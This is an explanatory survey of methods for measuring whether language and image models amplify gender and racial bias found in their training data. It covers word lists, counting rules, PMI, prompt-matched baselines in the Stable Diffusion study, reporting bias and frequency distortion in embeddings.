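Bommasani and Liang represent women and men with 20 words each, mostly pronouns or family words such as "she", "her", "daughter" and "aunt". The female list has "femen", apparently a misprint of "females", where the male list has "males". Neither list includes first names or titles, so a passage about "Ms Ortiz, an engineer" counts towards neither gender unless a pronoun follows. News reports often identify people by name and title, so the lists may miss more people in news than in fiction.

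To test how much the choice of words matters, they shortened the lists at random and repeated their measurements on English Wikipedia. The rank correlation with the original results was 0.88 with five words per gender and 0.85 with three, so the order of the occupations was fairly stable. But a shorter list could still shift every percentage in the same direction, and shortening the lists could not show the effect of adding names or titles.

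Lists for race are weaker. Bommasani and Liang use surnames to represent White, Hispanic and Asian people. Their White list includes Williams, Johnson and Jackson, which are also common surnames among Black Americans. A passage about a Black engineer named Jackson would therefore count as a mention of White people.

Occupation words can be miscounted too, because many have several senses. Bommasani and Liang's list of professions includes "principal", "character", "substitute" and "comic". With a list like this, "the principal reason she left" counts as a link between women and running schools. Searching for "school principal" avoids the error but misses most mentions of real principals.

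Reading a random sample of matches shows how common false matches are, and each corpus needs its own check. Elazar and colleagues read 100 matches from each corpus for a search pattern meant to find phone numbers. In RedPajama, a general text corpus, 94% of the matches were phone numbers, compared with only 7% in LAION-2B-en, a collection of image captions.

### Setting the window

The window is the stretch of text in which two words must appear to count as co-occurring. A one-sentence window misses the link between "engineer" and "she" in "The engineer sat down. She opened her laptop." A longer window catches it but also picks up more gendered words that refer to other people.

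Bommasani and Liang tested windows of one to five sentences against human judgment. Readers decided whether each of a set of English Wikipedia passages about eight professions associated the profession with women, men or neither. An automatic count used the word lists instead. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.73 for one sentence, 0.81 for two, and 0.90 for three, four and five. Bommasani and Liang chose three sentences, the length at which a second measure of agreement was also highest.

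Five researchers not involved in the project labelled 40 passages, and their judgments were fairly consistent, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But eight professions are very few for a rank correlation, and two of them, businessman and businesswoman, have their gender in the name.

The correlations also hide large differences in the percentages. The table converts Bommasani and Liang's scores into the share of women for each profession.

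| Profession | Human readers | Automatic count |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | 0% | 13.2% |
| Businessman | 0% | 15.9% |
| Soldier | 2.7% | 14.2% |
| Pilot | 8.3% | 23.5% |
| Librarian | 39.5% | 22.5% |
| Dancer | 66.7% | 53.9% |
| Nurse | 87.3% | 59.7% |
| Businesswoman | 100% | 95.3% |

Nurses were 87% women according to the readers but 60% according to the automatic count. For every profession except librarians, the automatic figure was closer to parity than the human one, probably because many passages contain gendered words about someone other than the worker. On average, the professions were 38 points from parity by human judgment and 27 by automatic count. A study that counted words in the corpus but had people label the model's stories could therefore find about 10 points of amplification in a model that had copied its corpus perfectly.

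### Deciding what counts as an association

Suppose every passage about engineers contains exactly three gendered words, each chosen independently, and 30% of these words are female. A researcher who counts words will find 30% women. A researcher who counts only passages with a single gender, as Bommasani and Liang do, will get a very different answer:

- All three words are female in 0.3³ = 2.7% of passages.
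- All three words are male in 0.7³ = 34.3% of passages.
- The share of women is 2.7 / (2.7 + 34.3), or about 7%.

A researcher must use the same counting rule for the corpus and the model's output. If they counted words in the corpus but single-gender passages in the output, the share of women would appear to fall from 30% to 7% even if the output were a perfect copy of the corpus.

Applying the same rule to both texts is still not enough if they contain different numbers of gendered words. The table extends the example to passages of different lengths and adds a third rule, which counts a passage once for each gender it mentions.

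| Gendered words per passage | Count every word | Count single-gender passages | Count each gender mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | 16% | 36% |
| 3 | 30% | 7% | 40% |
| 5 | 30% | 1% | 45% |

If the corpus passages had two gendered words each and the model's stories had five, the share of women would appear to fall from 16% to 1% under the single-gender rule, but rise from 36% to 45% if each gender mentioned were counted. Cutting the stories into passages as long as those from the corpus reduces this problem, and reporting the average number of gendered words per passage for both sets would show whether any of it remains.

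Real text is less extreme because gendered words are not independent. A passage about one woman may use "she" five times, for example. If all the gendered words in every passage agreed, the three rules would all give 30%. Bommasani and Liang found in pilot tests on Wikipedia that the single-gender rule, which excludes mixed passages, made the labels more accurate and lost fairly few correct ones. Counting every word can let a long story about one man outweigh several short mentions of women.

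### Turning counts into shares or PMI

The simplest result is a share. If 1,000 passages link engineers with women and 6,000 link them with men, the share for women is 1,000 out of 7,000, or 14%.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) also takes into account how common each word is overall. For an occupation x and a group y, it is:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))]

P(x) is the proportion of passages that mention the occupation, P(y) is the proportion that mention the group, and P(x, y) is the proportion that mention both. If the two were independent, P(x, y) would equal P(x) × P(y) and the PMI would be zero. With base-2 logarithms, the ratio of P(x, y) to P(x) × P(y) doubles with each unit increase in PMI and halves with each unit decrease.

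Suppose the 7,000 passages come from a corpus of one million, of which 10,000 mention engineers and 200,000 mention women. Then P(x) is 0.01, P(y) is 0.2 and P(x, y) is 0.001. The PMI is log₂(0.001 / 0.002), or −1, so engineers and women appear together half as often as they would by chance. If 400,000 passages mention men, the PMI for engineers and men is log₂(0.006 / 0.004), or about 0.58.

The gap between the two values is about 1.58, which corresponds to a factor of three. Passages about men outnumber those about women by six to one among engineers and by two to one in the whole corpus, so the ratio is three times as high among engineers. If the ratio among engineers matched the corpus, the gap would be zero, even though women would still be only a third of engineers. PMI is therefore suitable for comparing an occupation with the base rate, and shares for comparing it with parity.

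PMI is hard to use on text generated from prompts that specify the subject. If every story in the output is about an engineer, P(x) is 1 and the PMI is zero whether 5% or 95% of the engineers are women. Pooling stories about many occupations solves this, but the researcher's choice of occupations then sets the base rate of women. Adding stories about nurses would raise the overall share of women and lower the PMI between women and engineers, even if the stories about engineers stayed the same. Text generated without a prompt avoids this problem, and Bommasani and Liang used 250,000 such samples from GPT-2. Like other measures based on ratios, PMI also fails when a count is zero or very small.

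### Words that refer to someone else

In "the engineer thanked his wife", a human reader can tell that only "his" reveals the engineer's gender. An automatic count of gendered words near "engineer" would classify the passage as mixed and discard it if "wife" is on its female list. In "the nurse told him to wait", the count would record a male nurse, although "him" refers to someone else.

Programs that work out which person each pronoun refers to can remove many of these errors, but they may introduce their own bias. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) mentions WinoBias, a test for gender bias in such programs. If a program relies on stereotypes to decide whether "she" means the doctor or the nurse, the corpus will look more stereotyped than it is, and real amplification by the language model will look smaller. Checking a sample by hand, and marking ambiguous sentences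 as such, would show how often this happens.

The "his" in "Every engineer should check his work" is a masculine generic, a male word that doesn't refer to a man. Whether to count it depends on the test. A model learns from "his" whatever the writer meant, so the sentence belongs in a reference for which pronoun follows "engineer", but not in a count of how many of the engineers described are men. English also allows "their" in this sentence, which leaves no gender to count. In languages where the noun for an engineer is itself masculine or feminine, the problem affects almost every mention. Explicit labels such as "female engineer" need to be handled separately, because most test prompts leave gender out.

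### Counting the text that the model saw

Developers filter raw text before training, so the reference should come from the filtered version. Islam and Zaman cite an earlier audit which found that the filters for C4, a widely used web corpus, had removed a disproportionate amount of text associated with minorities. Counts from the unfiltered web pages would overstate how much of that text remained in the training data.

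Elazar and colleagues found that more than 60% of the documents in The Pile had an exact duplicate, largely because its creators had deliberately repeated some sources. In RedPajama, the figure was about 50%. The researcher should keep these copies when counting, because a model trained on three copies of an article processed it three times. If the developer removed duplicates before training, the researcher should count only the text that remained.

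A developer may also repeat a source during training without storing extra copies of it. The share of women then has to reflect how often the model saw each source:

share of women = Σ wₛFₛ / Σ wₛ(Fₛ + Mₛ)

For each source s, Fₛ and Mₛ are the numbers of passages about women and men, and wₛ is the number of times the model read that source. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 passages about engineers from the web, 30% of them about women, and 200 from an encyclopedia, 10% of them about women. Counting each passage once gives 26.7% women. If the model read the web passages once and the encyclopedia three times, the correct figure is 22.5%. A researcher who ignored the repetition would report about 4 points of amplification in a model whose output matched its training text exactly.

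The formula gives equal weight to each time a text is used in training. Text from the end of training may affect a model more than text from the beginning, and no simple weight accounts for that. Reporting separate shares for each stage of training at least shows whether the order could matter.

The amount of news in a corpus is hard to measure, which complicates any attempt to attribute a model's associations to the press. Elazar and colleagues found that nytimes.com supplied more pages to C4 than any other website, yet those pages were less than 0.05% of the total. News is spread over so many sites that measuring it requires a long list of news addresses or a program that recognises news articles. Some corpora, including C4 and RedPajama, keep the web addresses needed to use such a list. Developers seldom report the amount of news. In Islam and Zaman's audit, only three of the 41 entries,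 including Olmo 3, met the requirement for describing which kinds of sources the text came from.

### When the corpus is unpublished

Without access to the training corpus, researchers can at best approximate a test of amplification by comparing the model's output with a public collection of text. The value of this comparison depends on how closely the public text matches the training corpus.

The best substitutes for an unreleased corpus follow a published description of its sources and proportions. The developers of BERT described a corpus of Wikipedia and books but did not release it, so Trhlik and colleagues rebuilt it from a copy of Wikipedia and a newer collection of books, keeping the original size and proportions. RedPajama reproduces the corpus of Llama 1, a 2023 model from Meta, using the sources and proportions listed in Meta's report. Meta's reports on later Llama models give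 no equivalent breakdown, and Islam and Zaman warn against assuming that models with the same family name were trained on the same data.

Using a corpus built from different sources can shift the reference considerably. Trhlik and colleagues compared their rebuilt BERT corpus with BabyLM, a small collection that includes speech to children, children's books and subtitles. Male words made up 1.83% of the BERT corpus and female words 1.30%, so 42% of its gendered words were female. In BabyLM, the figures were 2.07% and 1.03%, so 33% of gendered words were female. Switching between the two corpora changes the base rate by about 8 percentage points, as much as many of the effects researchers want to measure.

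When a recent model has no published training recipe, researchers usually use the public web as a stand-in for its training corpus. infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* describes a tool that counts strings in a 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Infini-News' *API v2* describes a similar tool for an archive of news pages, which can restrict a count to particular years. These tools show how often a phrase appears on the web or in the news, but not which pages a developer kept. The developer may also have used licensed private text, data from its own products or text generated by another model, little of which will be in a web archive.

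Comparing a model with several public corpora gives some idea of the uncertainty. If women are between 22% and 28% of the engineers in all of the corpora and 24% of those in the model's output, there is no sign of amplification. If they are 10% of the engineers in the output, it is reasonable to suspect amplification, but the model's private training corpus could still be more skewed than any of the public ones.

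Knowing how much of the corpus came from the web would allow a firmer conclusion. Suppose half of the passages about engineers came from web pages, and 25% of those were about women. Even if the unpublished half mentioned no women, 12.5% of all the passages about engineers would be about women, so a model whose engineers were 10% women would have exaggerated the bias in its corpus. This argument requires knowing the composition of the corpus and having some assurance that filtering did not change the web figure. The makers of most open-weight models in Islam and Zaman's audit disclosed how much text they used, but none adequately described the kinds of sources it came from.

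## Matching the training text to the test prompts

Counting every passage about engineers in a training corpus can give the wrong baseline. A typical test prompt asks for a story or picture of an engineer without specifying gender, but much of the training text specifies it right away, with a phrase such as "a female engineer" or a first name. If writers specify gender more often for female engineers than for male ones, the passages that leave it out will be more male than the corpus as a whole. A model that learned both patterns correctly will then respond to an open prompt with more men than the overall count predicts, and the difference will look like amplification.

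The overall baseline is P(woman | engineer), the probability that an engineer in the corpus is a woman. The prompt calls for P(woman | engineer, gender not stated). Let T be the share of women among all the people in an occupation, f the proportion of those women whose gender the text states, and m the same proportion for men. Then:

P(woman | occupation, gender not stated) = T(1 − f) / [T(1 − f) + (1 − T)(1 − m)]

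If f and m are equal, the result is simply T. If f is larger, the result is lower than T.

Seshadri and colleagues measured these proportions for mechanics in LAION, the public collection of web images and captions used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Captions stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male mechanics. Women were 17.6% of all mechanics in the training images, so the formula puts their share at about 9% among mechanics whose captions leave gender out. A generator that copied its training data perfectly could therefore show women in about 9% of its images for "a photo of a mechanic" and appear to have amplified the bias by almost 9 points.

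### The Stable Diffusion study

Seshadri and colleagues tested two versions of Stable Diffusion, 1.4 and 1.5, on 62 occupations. They used four prompts: "A photo of the face of" someone in the occupation, "A portrait photo of" them, and a photo of them "smiling" or "at work". They generated 500 images for each pair of occupation and prompt, or 124,000 per version. They also drew 500 random training examples per occupation from the captions that mention it. They kept images with a single clear face and labelled the gender with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a caption. CLIP's labels matched the majority view of seven people for 98% of the images in a sample of 200.

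Version 1.4 appeared to amplify bias by 12.57 points, measured as the change in distance from parity. But 59.5% of the captions stated a gender, through a word such as "woman", a pronoun or a first name, and none of the prompts did. Captions also tended to state women's gender less often in occupations where women were more common (a correlation of −0.46).

Seshadri and colleagues then kept the prompts fixed and changed which training images they compared with the generated ones. In one method, they dropped every caption that stated a gender. In another, they kept the 500 captions for each occupation that were closest in meaning to the prompt, as judged by a separate language model. The second method also deals with words that have several senses. In the random sample, captions containing "president" included ones about the heads of Planned Parenthood and a local business association, while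 the generator mostly drew national leaders, often American ones. The closest captions were also mostly about national leaders.

Finally, they turned the comparison round and used the training captions themselves as prompts, with ten images for each.

| Training examples used as the baseline | Amplification, version 1.4 | Amplification, version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
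| Captions that state no gender | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Captions closest to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Closest captions that state no gender | 4.35 | 3.59 |
| All captions, also used as the prompts | 0.68 | – |

About two-thirds of the apparent amplification in version 1.4 disappeared when Seshadri and colleagues combined the two methods. The drop to 0.68 points is less impressive than it looks, because a caption that mentions a woman leaves little doubt about which gender to draw, and the generator drew the right one for 98.4% of such captions. For captions that didn't mention gender, amplification was 2.05 points. Memorisation of the captions doesn't seem to explain the low figures, since amplification with paraphrased captions was 0.69 points overall and 2.49 points for those that didn't mention gender.

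The paper's introductory example fits this account exactly. Women were 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% in the output, and they were also 10% of the training engineers whose captions didn't mention gender. The detailed results fit less closely. There, women were 20.6% of the engineers in the training images and between 0% and 10.6% in the output, depending on the prompt and version.

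### What matching left unexplained

After both adjustments, version 1.4 still showed 1.11 points of amplification for the "face" prompt, 8.72 for "portrait", 3.06 for "smiling" and 4.05 for "at work". Only the "portrait" and "at work" figures were statistically distinguishable from zero.

Much of the "portrait" result looks like a general shift towards men. Averaged over all 62 occupations, the published percentages are about 45% women in the training images, 45% in the output for "face" and only 29% for "portrait". Because men are the majority in the training images for 39 of the occupations, drawing more men across occupations counts as amplification, much as it did in Wang and Russakovsky's tests on COCO. The cause of the shift is still unclear. If LAION's portrait captions lean male, choosing similar captions should have captured at least part of that lean.

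The generator was trained on LAION, but it encodes prompts with a component of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on data it has not published. Some of the remaining amplification could reflect associations in that data, but Seshadri and colleagues could not determine how much.

Averaging over prompts can hide problems like this. Version 1.4 generated 1.6%, 0%, 0.2% and 35.3% women for the four mechanic prompts. The average is 9.3%, almost exactly the 9% the formula predicts, though none of the four results is close to 9%.

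Seshadri and colleagues also left out occupations that switched direction, which matters even more. For the "face" prompt, the published percentages show that 14 of the 62 occupations switched. Surgeons went from 30% women to 83%, for example, and supervisors from 65% to 18%. The other 48 average 10.24 points of amplification, the figure reported for that prompt before any matching. If all 62 are included and reversals count as negative, as in Zhao and colleagues' 2017 formula, the average falls to about 1 point. So even the unmatched result is evidence of amplification only among occupations that kept their direction. Gender marking can't explain the surgeons' reversal either, because leaving out captions that mark women as female would make the baseline more male.

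A larger study has since measured the same link between data and output without matching captions to prompts. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the people in 107.5 million images from an earlier LAION collection. For each of about 2,600 social categories, they calculated the share of women in images whose captions contained the word, including captions that stated a gender. A straight line fitted to these shares accounted for roughly 60–70% of the variation in gender bias across categories, both in CLIP models and in Stable Diffusion. They attribute the rest to more complicated effects of the data or to amplification in the models. Differences between captions and prompts may also contribute, since the Stable Diffusion prompts had the form "A picture of a sailor". Because the gender labels come from the images, anyone with access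 to them could repeat the analysis using only captions that don't state a gender.

### Why writers state some facts and leave out others

People don't write about things in proportion to how often they happen. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, called this reporting bias. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times. "Was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time". Their explanation begins with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People mention that a pencil is blue but not that it is yellow, because the listener already expects yellow.

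"Female mechanic" fits that pattern, but Gordon and Van Durme add that people also mention unsurprising facts they care about. For example, "brown hair" is more common in text than "red hair", even though red hair is mentioned far more often than its rarity would suggest. Most people care about gender at least as much as hair colour, so they may well state it even when it is what the reader expects.

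Ju, Ulrich and Williams (2024) tested the surprise explanation in *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?*, using 119 billion words from Reddit and 3 billion from Wikipedia. They counted how often "male", "female" or a similar adjective described someone in one of 37 occupations. If writers mainly marked exceptions, these adjectives should be most common in occupations that one gender dominates. But the correlation between adjective use and gender imbalance was close to zero (0.13 on Reddit and −0.12 on Wikipedia). On Reddit, mentions of either gender were more common in occupations with a larger share of women, with correlations of about 0.5, but there was little sign of this pattern on Wikipedia.

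The two studies measured different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the LAION result. Seshadri and colleagues counted names and pronouns as well as adjectives, and they could see the gender of people whose captions didn't state it. Ju and colleagues had to use US labour statistics instead. Their result is also compatible with the confound, which depends on the difference between f and m within one occupation. If writers mark 40% of female nurses and 40% of male nurses, dropping the marked passages leaves the share of women unchanged. If they mark 40% of female nurses and 60% of male nurses, the share of women in the baseline rises. Researchers therefore can't apply LAION's marking rates to Reddit or news, and have to measure the rates in each corpus.

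Shwartz and Choi (2020) asked in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* whether language models exaggerate reporting bias itself. They had BERT and two other early models complete phrases such as "The person is" and compared the scores with how often each verb follows "person is" in Google's counts of web text, so the contexts were fairly well matched. The models rated rare events such as dying as more common than they are in life or in the counts. But the models were not trained on Google's text. Shwartz and Choi suggest that BERT overestimates dying because it was trained on Wikipedia, which has many biographies of dead people. A model that accurately reproduced the frequencies in Wikipedia would therefore seem to exaggerate the bias when compared with general web text.

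Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models for the typical colours of objects and concluded that very large ones, such as GPT-3 and PaLM, can overcome some kinds of reporting bias. But more text does not restore everything that writers leave out. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, found that captions in web-scale collections rarely express counts, negation, or relations in space and time. Models that combine images and text remained poor at these even with more data and parameters, but improved with annotations written to supply the missing information. By the same logic, a bigger corpus won't make writers mark women and men equally often.

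### Matching contexts in text

When an image's caption doesn't specify a person's gender, a researcher can check the picture. Text has no picture, so the researcher has to find passages that leave gender open at first and specify it later, such as "The plumber said that she would come back on Monday." The words before "she" serve as the prompt.

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 plumbers, 250 of them women. Writers state the gender when they first mention the plumber for 150 of the women and 150 of the men.

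| | Women | Men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| All plumbers | 250 | 750 | 25% |
| Gender stated at once | 150 | 150 | 50% |
| Gender revealed only later | 100 | 600 | 14.3% |

If 14% of the plumbers in a model's stories are women, the model appears to amplify bias by 11 points when compared with the overall baseline, but that share matches the one in training passages that resemble the prompt. If only 8% are women, the gap from the overall baseline is 17 points. The difference between the two baselines accounts for 10.7 of those points, and the remaining 6.3 are evidence that the model exaggerated the bias.

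A third kind of passage never indicates the plumber's gender, so it is left out of the count. If most of these passages are about men, even the matched baseline will overstate the share of women, and the text alone can't be used to correct the error.

Recent studies of text still mostly use overall counts. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) checked whether speech-translation models give each term the gender it most often has in MuST-C, their training corpus. None of the models followed those frequencies closely, and the paper concludes that training-data imbalances cannot fully explain gender bias. That may be right, but a term's overall frequency combines sentences that may give different clues about gender. A fairer test would compare each translation with training sentences that give the same clues as the sentence being translated.

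Gadhia and colleagues examined fine-tuning data made up of instructions paired with answers, and labelled the gender of each mention of an occupation in both. For a prompt that doesn't specify gender, the closest match would be the pairs in which the instruction names an occupation without a gender and the answer supplies one. Nobody appears to have counted how many of those answers describe women, but if most do, they could explain why the model described workers as women more often after fine-tuning, even though mentions of the occupations in the data were mostly male.

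In Gadhia and colleagues' tests, the results depended on whether the prompt stated gender. When it did, each stage of post-training made stories about men more varied in content, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. For stories about women, the increase was 0.27 after fine-tuning and not statistically significant after the later stages. When the prompt left gender open, this difference between women and men largely disappeared. Adding a university degree to the profile roughly doubled the odds that the model wrote about a woman, so a baseline for that prompt should ideally come from passages about graduates.

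Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?*, tried to remove the influence of context altogether. Using word counts from The Pile, they scored each word by its PMI with "she" minus its PMI with "he". They had ChatGPT write sentences around words with scores near zero, then discarded any sentence that contained a strongly gendered word. One remaining sentence is "We appreciate that she's here", which works equally well with "he". They called a model neutral on a sentence if neither the "she" version nor the "he" version was more than 1.65 times as probable as the other. Across several sets of sentences, the 28 models they tested were neutral on only 9% to 41% of the sentences.

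Belem and colleagues conclude that bias does not come only from gendered words. But their test does not show amplification, because it checks whether the models give "he" and "she" equal probability. A score of zero means only that a word matches the corpus's base rate. If the corpus contains two "he"s for every "she", a model that reproduces it faithfully should give "he" about twice the probability of "she" in a sentence made of zero-scoring words, and the test would count that as bias.

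Base rates can't explain all of the results, though. On the shortest sentences, Meta's OPT model with 6.7 billion parameters strongly favoured "he", while EleutherAI's Pythia model with 12 billion favoured "she". Pythia was trained on The Pile, and OPT was trained partly on it. If male pronouns are more common in The Pile, as male words are in the corpora that Trhlik and colleagues counted, then Pythia favoured the pronoun that is less common in its training text.

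Ju and colleagues used a method close to a text version of prompting with captions. They gave Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, the title and first 256 words of Wikipedia articles and had it write new ones. They studied how often gender adjectives appear in the results, but a researcher could use the same design to test amplification by keeping only the openings that mention a worker without revealing the worker's gender, then comparing the model's continuations with the original authors'.

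### How closely to match

The main objection to this approach is that people don't write prompts like training captions. Someone who asks Stable Diffusion for a portrait of a mechanic gets men almost every time, even though the model would have drawn more women from a longer description. Seshadri and colleagues accept that practitioners are unlikely to use exact captions, and they treat the 0.68 result as a lower bound.

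Matching on too many details can also hide amplification. A description of a person's name, clothes and hair usually reveals their gender if it is detailed enough. If a researcher matched on all of those details, almost any competent model would reproduce the baseline gender ratio, including one that drew only men whenever the details were missing.

A sensible limit is to match training passages on what the prompt states or leaves out, not on what the model adds. Every neutral prompt leaves gender out, so it is fair to drop training passages that state it. But if a model responds to "engineer" with a story about a man in a hard hat on an oil rig, the researcher should not restrict the baseline to passages about oil rigs, because the model may be exaggerating the bias through its choice of setting.

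Choosing captions by similarity is harder to judge because the language model that measures similarity may itself be biased, as Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge. If it places captions about men closer to the word "engineer", the baseline becomes more male and the measured amplification falls, whether or not those captions are a better match. The researchers used a different model from the one inside Stable Diffusion, but two models trained on web text could easily share a stereotype. Dropping captions that state a gender avoids this problem, so the 8.66 figure is easier to defend than the 4.35.

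Matching also leaves less data. Dropping the gendered captions left an average of 202 of the 500 examples per occupation, which widens the margin of error on a share of 20% from about 3.5 to 5.5 percentage points. Belem and colleagues' strictest filter left only 409 of the 1,586 sentences in WinoBias.

Studies should report both baselines. Comparing the model's output with the matched baseline shows whether the model strengthened an association it had learned for prompts of that kind. Comparing it with the overall baseline shows whether people who ask for a mechanic see a smaller share of women than the training data contained, which can happen even if the model copied every pattern correctly.

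The two cases also need different fixes. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble real prompts. If a developer deleted the gender words from every caption about mechanics, the share of women in pictures whose captions don't mention gender would rise from about 9% to 17.6%, without adding any pictures. Retraining on the edited captions would then show how much of the gap came from how people wrote the originals.

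## How word frequency distorts the comparison

Differences in word frequency can distort a comparison even when the training passages match the prompts. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini et al., 2022) reports 11.8 million uses of "he" in English Wikipedia and 3.5 million of "she". Such differences can affect the measuring method, changing a score even when the associations in the text stay the same. They can also affect the model itself, which has far more to learn from when a name appears a million times than a hundred times. Researchers should remove the distortion in the measurement, but if they also remove the effect on the model, they may erase some of the bias they want to measure.

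### Word embeddings and the shuffling test

A word embedding is a list of numbers, often 300 of them, that represents a word. A program calculates the numbers from a corpus in such a way that words with similar neighbours get similar lists. Each list can serve as a direction in space, and the usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The gender score of a word x is then:

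bias(x) = mean cos(x, a) − mean cos(x, b)

Here a stands for each word on a female list ("she", "daughter") and b for each word on a male list. A positive score means x is closer to the female words. Social scientists like these scores because they capture indirect links. For example, "engineer" may be close to "he" because both often appear near "machine", even if "engineer" and "he" seldom appear together.

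Valentini and colleagues scored the 222,144 words that appear at least 100 times in Wikipedia for gender bias, using two popular kinds of embedding, GloVe and skip-gram. Frequent words leaned male with both, and rare words leaned female with GloVe. This pattern could have reflected Wikipedia's text, if common words appear more often in writing about men.

To test whether the method itself creates the pattern, the researchers moved every word in the corpus to a random position and repeated the analysis, averaging the scores from five shuffles. Shuffling keeps each word's frequency but destroys its associations, so a sound method should find no bias. Frequent words still leaned male, with large effects for words that appear about 10,000 times or more, and rare words still leaned female in GloVe. The method therefore produces the pattern even when the text contains no word associations.

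Valentini and colleagues ran the same test on a score based on counts, the difference between a word's PMI with the female list and its PMI with the male list. This difference simplifies to Bordia and Bowman's score, which compares how often a word occurs near female words and near male ones. The score showed no clear dependence on frequency in the real corpus or the shuffled ones. However, it leaned slightly male at every frequency even after shuffling, and scores for rare words varied widely.

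In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2023), Valentini, Sosa and colleagues tested how much frequency alone can change a score. They deleted random sentences containing "he" from Wikipedia until the word appeared a million times, then 100,000, then 10,000, while "she" stayed almost as common as before. Because the remaining sentences were a random sample of the originals, "he" kept roughly the same mix of neighbouring words. Yet once "he" was rare enough, GloVe scored "war" and "battle" as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" as more male than "wrestler". With another method, FastText, every group of words came out female on average. The scores were just as unstable for "african" against "european" and "rich" against "poor".

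Differences in word frequency are a serious problem when comparing embeddings trained on a corpus with embeddings trained on a model's output. If the corpus has three times as many "he"s as "she"s and the output has equal numbers, the bias scores will differ even if the model has copied every association exactly.

Word frequency can distort a bias score even when the score correlates with a separate measure of bias. Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, trained embeddings on tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas and measured how much closer White names were to pleasant words than Black names were. Areas with higher scores also showed more anti-Black bias in a reaction-time test, with a correlation of 0.23. The association remained after they controlled for poverty, education and population. But when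 they controlled for how often Black names appeared in the tweets relative to White names, the coefficient fell to 0.06. Embeddings tend to place rare words near negative ones, so the score mostly reflected how rare Black names were in each area's tweets.

None of the study's five measures of prejudice and segregation kept a statistically significant link with the embedding score after this control. The evidence is weaker for residential segregation, whose coefficient only shrank from −0.19 to −0.12.

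### Why an embedding score and a count cannot be subtracted

Suppose a researcher finds that women are 25% of the engineers in a corpus and that "engineer" has a gender score of −0.08 in a model's embeddings. No formula converts −0.08 into a percentage of women. The same percentage can produce different scores for a common word and a rare one, or when the embeddings come from GloVe rather than skip-gram. Even a score of zero doesn't mean parity, because words in the shuffled corpora had no associations and still scored above or below zero.

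Rescaling both sets of figures to have the same average and spread would put them in the same units but remove the difference being measured. If a model doubled every association in its corpus, its rescaled scores would be identical to the corpus's.

Some researchers compare only the direction of the two figures. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) examines a model trained on hospital notes. For each word, it calculates the difference between two patient groups in the model's probability for the word and in the word's frequency per 10,000 words of notes. If the two differences have the same sign, the audit counts the finding as a reflection of the corpus, and otherwise as a contradiction. This avoids subtracting unlike quantities, but it cannot detect amplification, because a model that doubled a gap and a model that halved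 it would both count as reflecting the corpus.

A safer approach is to generate text from the model and apply the same counting rule to that text and the corpus. Researchers who need embeddings to capture indirect links should train the same kind of embedding on both texts, after making the gendered words equally common in the two.

### Errors from small counts

Counts are unreliable for rare words. Suppose a sample of training text contains eight passages that give a farrier's gender, and two are about women. The share of women is 25%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 65%. With 2,000 women in 8,000 passages, the share would be the same, but the interval would extend less than one percentage point either way. If 10% of the farriers in a model's stories are women, the larger sample gives strong evidence that the model is more skewed than the text, while the smaller one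 gives almost none.

If the corpus contains only those eight passages about farriers, the 25% is exact. But there is little reason to expect the model to reproduce it, because a model learns very little from eight passages. Its output will depend heavily on what it learned about blacksmiths, vets and other people who work with horses. A gap between 25% and 10% would then be better evidence of how the model generalises than of whether it exaggerates.

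Measures based on ratios are especially sensitive to small changes in low counts. Losing one of two passages that link women with farriers lowers their PMI by a full unit, while losing one of 2,000 lowers it by less than 0.001. More than half of the words that Valentini and colleagues scored appear only 100 to 316 times in 1.7 billion words. A word that appears 100 times has about 2,000 neighbours within ten words on either side. About 0.5% of the words in Wikipedia were on the female list, so by chance only about ten of those neighbours would be on it.

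Small counts distort the comparison more when researchers use them to choose which words to study. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 occupations, women are exactly 30% of the people in each, and a researcher samples 20 passages per occupation. By chance, about 35 of the occupations will have no more than two women in their 20 passages. These look like the most male-dominated jobs in the corpus, with an average of 9% women, so the researcher selects them. A model that has copied the corpus perfectly will make about 30% of the people in these jobs women, so it will appear to have moved 21 points closer to parity.

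The error reverses if the researcher starts with the model. Among 1,000 occupations with 20 stories each, about 35 will again seem to have 9% women, while a careful count of the corpus will give 30%. The model will appear to amplify bias by 21 points, although only the order of the steps has changed. Any study that collects a model's most stereotyped answers and then looks them up in the corpus risks this mistake.

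One solution is to choose the occupations from half of the passages and measure them in the other half, because chance errors in one half don't carry over to the other. Another is to take the occupations from an outside source, such as a list of jobs in labour statistics.

### Common groups in masked-model tests

Some effects of word frequency are real features of a model, but researchers may misinterpret them when testing for bias. BERT is a masked language model, meaning it learned by filling in blanks in sentences. To test such models for stereotypes, researchers often use CrowS-Pairs, a collection of sentence pairs that differ mainly in the group they mention, such as "He addressed the shareholders as the CEO" and the same sentence with "She". The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model rates the more stereotypical sentence as more likely, and 50% counts as unbiased.

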